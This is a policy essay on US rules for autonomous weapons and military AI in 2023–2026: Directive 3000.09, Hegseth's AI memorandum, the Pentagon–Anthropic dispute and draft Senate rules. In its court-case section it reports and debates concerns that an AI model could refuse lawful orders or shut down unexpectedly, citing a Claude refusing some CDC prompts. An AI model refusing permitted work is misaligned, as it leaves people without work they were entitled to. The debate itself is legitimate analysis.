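The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that an operator sends against a particular column of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

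Only some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials.

| Weapon or tool | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank that an operator chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while an operator can stop it | No | Local defence against objects, not people |
| Jammer that picks which radar to jam | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
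| Mine, or malware that picks its own targets | No | Outside the directive |
| Drone that hunts for any tank of one model | Yes, twice | Autonomous, with no exemption |
| Software that proposes buildings for a pilot to bomb | No, on the usual reading | Not itself a weapon, and a person decides |

The exemption for local defence in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 makes sense, because a crew facing a dozen missiles has no time to approve each interception. The 2012 version covered only places and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

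Whether a semi-autonomous weapon needs senior review depends on what its sponsor intends. It needs none if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Engineers could therefore build a drone able to attack by itself, and the military could field it without that review if it was intended for use only with an operator's approval. Commanders would need senior approval before using it any other way, but the drone would already be technically able to attack by itself.

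### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt must pass review before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows appropriate human judgment. They also check that the weapon will break off an attack or get input from an operator if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

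In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials check that the weapon has performed under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, that its operators are trained, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. A weapon that has already passed needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, though someone still has to decide which changes are substantial. Edgewood's researchers faced no such rule in 1957, when they argued that tests of stronger nerve agents merely extended old projects.

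Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers, whereas the Gulf War waivers of soldiers' consent lapsed after a year. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

None of this review is independent. The reviewing officials all work for the Secretary of Defense or advise him, and every member of the working group that supports them must be a federal employee or on active duty. The service developing a weapon decides whether to submit it for review. It can ask the working group for advice, and acquisition rules are supposed to require it to document any claim to an exemption, but the directive doesn't require it to publish its decision.

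In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had waived it. The first explanation could indicate restraint. Lawfare, a legal website, reports that some Pentagon leaders had treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, so developers may have kept a human in the process to avoid it. If so, the directive restrained the military partly because people in the military misunderstood it. But developers could also have avoided review by fitting their weapons into the exemptions.

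The public can't tell which of these later happened. Five days after the revised directive took effect, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the Defense Department still silent that autumn. Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming."

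By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver. These requirements don't stop the secretary from changing the limit.

### Judgment and control

The American standard competes with another undefined phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons and settings. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

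Suppose a commander launches a drone that will search ten square kilometres of desert for two hours and attack any missile launcher it finds. The commander has studied the area and knows that nobody lives there. This may satisfy the American standard, even though no one will see the launcher before the drone hits it. Supporters of meaningful human control would ask whether the commander can predict what the drone will attack and whether anyone can call it back. Some would accept this mission, but others would want a person to approve each target.

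The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. British rules require "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that 42 states endorsed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them.

A flexible standard is useful because it can cover both a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a crowded street. Horowitz says he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 version so that it could adapt to new technology. But a commander can also cut an operator's role from ten minutes of study to ten seconds without breaking any written rule. That would be harder to do if the standard set a fixed number, like the dose limit at Porton Down.

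### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Secretary until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The 90-day deadline was much shorter than the Pentagon normally allows for writing rules. In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and asserts that competitors have meanwhile used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but he cites no examples. The accusation is also hard to test because the United States has never defined how much oversight is appropriate.

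The order does not say whether the new version should be looser. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the order's timing worried critics because Pentagon leaders had told officials in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that enemies might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after one such accident.

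A defence official replied to the general criticism in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* by saying that, under Directive 3000.09, autonomous capabilities had always had a human operator "in the loop". The directive's 2023 text contains no such statement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human action. If the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, the claim is true, but it is also true of the desert drone. Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, was less worried about the update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role into law, which a Senate draft would partly do.

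It is not publicly clear whether Hegseth met the September deadline. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version was the latest known to have been published. Congress would learn of a new version because the law requires notice to the defence committees, but others might not.

### From Replicator to a new command

The directive's text changed little, but the pressure to field autonomous systems grew. In August 2023 Hicks, who had signed the revised directive seven months earlier, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that officials insisted humans would always be in control, but outside experts expected fast data processing and swarms to reduce people to supervisors. A spokeswoman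 would not tell Bajak whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under review.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, roughly 240 times as much, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up its own component.

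An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The memo's signatories wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They described the mission as quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

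Legro's account of service culture in the Second World War is a reason to watch the new command and the careers forming around it. No American service has so far built its identity around autonomous weapons, as the RAF had around bombing. But the command will have its own four-star headquarters, and the services have orders to create careers in robotics. The command's officers may come to understand best how these weapons fail, but they will also have more to lose than anyone before them from a strict reading of "appropriate" human judgment.

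### Autonomy under jamming in Ukraine

The strongest practical argument for autonomy comes from Ukraine. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and most depend on a radio link to a pilot. When jamming, hills or distance break the link, the drone usually crashes or drifts away. A typical strike also takes three to six people. Software that recognises a target and steers the drone over the last stretch can finish an attack after the signal fails, and its use is now routine in Ukraine.

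Most of this autonomy would not require a senior review under the American directive, because a weapon is semi-autonomous if the pilot picks the vehicle and the software only follows it. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, although the cable limits range and can snag. The third premise of the adversary-advantage claim, that the limit prevents an adequate response, is therefore weak for the kinds of autonomy most common at the front.

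It is stronger for drones that find their own targets. CSIS describes Russia's V2U as fully autonomous and its makers as free of Western ethical and regulatory limits. Much of the public information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has examined wreckage but also has an interest in how others see the threat. CSIS is also inconsistent about how far Russia has got. It writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia is closest, and later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". An official could use these two statements to justify very different policies.

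CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. But it proposes that American forces experiment on their own training grounds, and the directive does not count tests, exercises or experiments as fielding. CSIS also wants to widen the directive to cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), by a legal commentator, also favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

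### Target lists in Gaza

The gap that CSIS wants to close matters most where software proposes targets and people approve them. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said that an AI-assisted system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. Analysts had once produced about 50 a year there. Early in the war that began in October 2023, the military publicly described using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly.

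Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results. In *‘Lavender’*, an article for +972 Magazine, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a second system, Lavender, that rated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They said the army went ahead with the system even after a check of several hundred names found it wrong about 10% of the time.

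If those figures are right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 working days, and about 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly marked as militants. That doesn't mean Israel attacked them all. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, but several people with direct experience gave similar accounts.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law. This describes the software's purpose and the rules for analysts, but does not establish how long they actually spent examining each target.

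Even by the officers' account, a human approved the targets. Directive 3000.09 doesn't bind Israel, but an American commander could run the same process without a senior review, because the software would only suggest targets. But an officer with 20 seconds, a long queue and no access to the underlying evidence can do little more than approve what it suggests.

### The Iran campaign and the school at Minab

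American forces used AI on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners may have prepared many of them weeks earlier and many teams could have worked at once.

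In the first days of the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. According to NOTUS, a target record had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The mistake put the use of AI in targeting under scrutiny, but it does not show that AI chose the school. An old label could have misled a human analyst working without AI, or software could have copied it into a list of hundreds of targets and made it look freshly checked. To determine what happened, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the target, when someone last checked the label, and how long the reviewers had to assess it.

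The defence official told NOTUS that the operator and the commanders above him, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. This principle is sound for assigning blame, but it does little to help an operator who can't check the software's work in time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

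### The offices that check

The directive relies on testers and lawyers, and on commanders who can foresee harm to civilians. Hegseth has left the directive unchanged but weakened the offices that do this work.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the office sets testing standards for those weapons and approves the test plans of major programmes. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services still have their own testers, but they work for the organisations that want the weapons.

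Early in 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close the office that ran its programme for reducing civilian harm, and the centre that trained commands in this work. Lloyd Austin, the previous defence secretary, had started the programme in 2022 after American strikes killed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Congress had required the centre by statute, so the Pentagon could not lawfully abolish it alone, but a secretary can leave it with very few staff. Defenders of the cuts argue that the law of war binds every commander with or without a special office.

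In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. A secretary may choose his senior advisers, and no public evidence links the dismissals to a decision on an autonomous weapon. But the legal review of such weapons depends on lawyers who will tell a general no, and the dismissals may make the remaining lawyers less willing to do so.

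These changes are a form of erosion. They also matter when the deputy secretary waives the senior reviews, because testing and legal review are then the main protections left.

### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The American government argues that autonomy can reduce harm. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it told other governments that automated targeting can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Machines don't panic or seek revenge, and a drone can wait for a clearer view because it has no crew at risk.

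*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example of the human errors that such systems might prevent. In August 2009, Ray Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts also suggested it. He gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction.

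He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers infer intent from context while "AI computes; it does not judge". He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sea or at high altitude, where there is less to confuse them. His claim that more data and computing power can't give machines this judgment is the part of his argument most likely to prove wrong. But caution makes sense now even if he is wrong about that, because someone would first have to show in realistic tests that a machine does better than a platoon leader.

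Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer civilian deaths. If software halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets an air force carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Kochavi's figures suggest how much faster software can produce targets. The humanitarian argument therefore depends on commanders using the extra precision to be more careful, and the civilian-harm staff were there partly to help them do that.

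The argument from speed is strongest for missile defences, which the directive already exempts. It is weaker for attacks on fixed targets such as buildings. Commanders sometimes have only minutes to hit a mobile launcher, and an enemy willing to fire without checking could gain from that. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy must take account of "what the adversaries are doing". But if two sides let machines respond to each other's attacks, neither may have time to stop an exchange that began with a mistake.

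### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban. The United States does not support one, and in November 2023 it offered a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI instead. China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed the declaration when Bajak reported on it that month. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

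On 21 November 2026 the governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, and gave experts two years to draft a text. They left open whether it will be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The experts will have to decide how much human involvement to require, and a loose word such as "appropriate" would be the easiest for every government to accept.

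## How the Pentagon removed limits on military AI in 2026

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for all of the Pentagon's AI, from maintenance software to weapons. An advisory board of technology executives and academics had proposed them after 15 months of consultation. In outline, they were:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they build and use.
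- Equitable: staff take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and methods.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers test its safety within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

In June 2022, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a plan to carry out the principles. It assigned specific offices tasks such as training staff, improving test methods and drafting contract terms that would let the government test suppliers' AI independently.

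These limits had little legal force. Esper issued the principles in a memorandum, so outsiders could not sue over a breach, and any later secretary could withdraw them with another memorandum. Their strongest protection was the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with them, but a secretary can change that directive too.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

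Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a six-page memorandum to senior commanders and officials (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum mentions neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09. Hegseth based his argument on competition, writing that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins".

Hegseth told commanders to build on the United States' existing lead. He did not claim that the country was losing, and he named no other country that was catching up or had dropped a limit of its own. This is a weak form of the adversary-advantage claim, because the advantage is one an adversary might gain later. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the case for haste depends on the size of the lead, and Hegseth gave no estimate of it, at least outside the classified annex.

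Hegseth also told staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling commanders to field systems that might not work as intended. But "alignment" can also mean agreement between departments, and he used it in roughly that sense elsewhere in the memorandum. He may only have meant that nobody should wait for every office to sign off, but an official can still quote the sentence to justify fielding a doubtful system.

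On either reading, the ranking can't be right for every system. If a tool that summarises supply reports makes a mistake, someone may lose an hour. One of the memorandum's seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. A mistake there could kill the wrong people, so a few months' delay might be worth it.

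To speed up the work, Hegseth then ordered the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He told staff to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification, contracting and security approvals, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Michael also receives monthly progress reports on the priority projects, so he is responsible for their speed and also controls the board that can waive rules slowing them down.

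The targets also encourage speed. Hegseth asked for measures of how fast each project deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions, but not for a count of accidents or near misses. He wanted the military to have suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of reliability, because a month gives engineers little time for testing, and they can't test a chatbot within "well-defined uses" if three million people may use it for almost anything.

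A section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" kept the policy's old name but changed its content. Esper had asked staff to minimise unintended bias, whereas Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interfered with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. This part is defensible, because commanders need accurate answers, including unwelcome ones. But in the same paragraph he ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to add an any-lawful-use clause to every contract for AI services, which lets the military use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

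Finally, he told the Chief Digital and AI Office to make all existing AI policy consistent with the memorandum, but did not list the policies to change.

### What the memorandum left standing

| Limit | Position after the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Statutes and the law of war | Unchanged |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, but not protected from the board or the order to align policy |
| The 2020 principles | Not cancelled, but exposed to the order to align policy |
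| Internal rules on testing and security | In force until the board waives them |
| Suppliers' usage policies | Due to give way to any-lawful-use clauses |

Only the item in the first row is clearly beyond the board's power to waive. The reviews of autonomous weapons are a Pentagon rule, so on a literal reading the board could waive them. However, the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary, and the Pentagon would still have to notify Congress.

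Hegseth therefore repealed very little. If he had openly cancelled the five principles, he would have had to explain which one was a mistake, and it is hard to argue against "governable", for example. The principles can remain official policy while other offices erode them by rewriting the guidance that gave them practical effect. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened, because waivers and revised internal guides need not be made public.

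### Orders to the services and the president's memorandum

The services could not easily ignore the strategy. Hegseth gave every military department and combatant command 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the seven priority projects. Each service chief and combatant commander also had 30 days to appoint someone to lead AI integration. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI or autonomy would face a budget review, so a service that later wrote its own AI strategy had a financial reason to put adoption first.

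In June, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 made much of the same programme presidential policy, including the removal of barriers to rapid deployment. It added an accusation missing in January, that competitors were using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. So the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove barriers five months before the president publicly gave an adversary's lack of restraint as a reason.

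### The dispute with Anthropic

By then the demand for unrestricted use had led to a public fight with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

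Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The Pentagon had not treated the restrictions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in place, after 18 months of vetting.

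In autumn 2025, before Hegseth's memorandum, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

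NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the restrictions weren't preventing anything it planned to do, and the third premise of the adversary-advantage claim fails. But plans change in a war, and officials could reasonably object to renegotiating with a supplier during one. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are most useful if the Pentagon's plans change.

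Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

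The formal designations followed in March. Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the four-page assessment that justified them. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, and said the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Two days later he emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on a new draft of the contract.

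Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. It rested on a statute about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic had also shown, without contradiction, that it could not reach a model after the military had installed it. The government's only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

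On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which was made under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave weight to "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as Reuters reported. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

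Katsas's concern applies even if Anthropic has no secret access, because a model trained to avoid certain tasks could refuse a lawful order without anyone at the company intervening. At the hearing in May, he said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Something similar happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests models before it uses them, but testers can't try every prompt. The majority's position is harder to defend because other companies' models can refuse orders too, and the Pentagon did not label those companies a risk.

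On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse predicts a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

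### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon's supporters argue first that military AI should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to fight under many different codes that no legislator had approved. A company with worse judgment than Anthropic's could use the same power to refuse to help defend an ally it disliked. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a practical version of this argument in its response to Lin's ruling. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but warns of "operational uncertainty" when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

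As an example, Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. No officer facing incoming missiles should have to do that. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions, but this requirement alone would be a serious objection to relying on Claude in combat.

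Anthropic's defenders argue that a manufacturer knows where its product is unreliable and may refuse to sell it for those uses. A parachute maker, for example, can refuse to sell for jumps from a height at which its parachutes don't open reliably, and that doesn't amount to dictating airborne tactics. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, not from wanting to second-guess military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. The law may also be a poor substitute for such a limit where it hasn't kept up with the technology. No American statute sets how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, so "any lawful use" leaves that question largely to the Pentagon's own policy and lawyers.

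The two positions conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument from democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else when it can't accept a supplier's terms, but it doesn't justify barring contractors from using Claude on non-military work, as Hegseth's original order did. The argument is also weaker because an appointed secretary imposed the any-lawful-use rule by memorandum and Congress never voted on it.

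A supplier's refusal is still a poor way to limit a military. Anthropic could not have detected a breach, its leaders could drop the restriction at any time, and its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using a competitor's model for the same task.

### Google and OpenAI change their policies

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Two of the largest had already loosened their limits. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It dropped that promise in February 2025. In a blog post, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Their argument is close to the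 adversary-advantage claim, although they did not say that a rival had broken any particular limit.

OpenAI had already deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, while keeping a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his view needs support from someone with less at stake.

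Both companies could say that they had corrected rules that were too broad. OpenAI's old wording would have excluded harmless work for the armed forces, and a careful company that stays out of defence may leave the work to a careless one. Still, each change made it easier for the Pentagon to replace a supplier that refused. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the Clearinghouse's docket lists a brief they filed in a personal capacity supporting the company.

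### The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027

Congress could settle much of this by deciding what is lawful. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. They largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them, Arms Control Today reports. The main provisions would:

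- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force"
- require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
- make the military keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- turn the reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law and set criteria for testing
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
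- ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Codifying the reviews would limit Hegseth's memorandum in two ways. The Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the reviews, because it can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. Any-lawful-use clauses cover only lawful uses, so every limit Congress wrote into law would automatically apply to every supplier's AI. The Pentagon would keep its access without negotiating with each company, and elected legislators would set the limits, as the Pentagon's supporters say they should.

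The incident repository would fill a gap in the January strategy, which measures how fast the military adopts AI but not how often the AI fails. Target records would also help anyone investigating a strike like the one on the school at Minab.

The draft is weaker than it appears from this list. It does not define "appropriate", though the duties to allow supervision and intervention give the word some meaning. The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigned much of the checking to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Hegseth had already cut and whose budget the Pentagon proposed to reduce by two thirds. The legal duty to test weapons in realistic conditions will have little effect if the office has too few people to do the testing.

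Critics wanted the committee to go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from both nuclear targeting and launch decisions, but the committee left out the ban on targeting. The omission matters because a president could personally decide to launch while relying on a target list or a warning that software had produced. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Biden administration had promised to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance, one of Anthropic's two concerns, are also less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

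O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, whose bill supplied parts of the text, presented it as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust protections in the final bill.

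The provisions were not yet law in early December. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers have to agree on one text, and negotiators can drop anything that only one chamber wants. They also face pressure to leave out disputed additions. In November, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, called for a bill without new controls on AI chip exports. Those controls compete with the weapons rules for space in the same bill, though he was not arguing against the weapons rules themselves.

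## Institutional features that went with erosion or restraint

It is too early to know whether the Pentagon's limits on AI and autonomous weapons will hold. Of the eight older limits, whose outcomes are known, six gave way, at least for a time, and two held. Comparing all ten helps show what the failures had in common and whether the limits that held were different.

### Ten limits compared

The scoring rules are these:

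- Who could undo it: "inside" if the organisation that would use the forbidden method, or its own head, could set the limit aside alone, and "outside" if someone else had to agree.
- Public: yes if outsiders could read the rule at the time.
- Independent review: yes if people whose careers and budgets did not depend on the programme examined particular uses beforehand.
- Precise: yes if the wording settled whether the disputed act fell under the limit.
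- Wanted: yes if the service had asked for the capability or planned around it, and "split" if commanders or navies differed.
- Retaliation: yes if the enemy had, or could soon get, the means to reply in kind. A dash marks limits that protect a military's own people.
- Complaint: yes if the people harmed could take their case to a body able to stop the practice while it continued.

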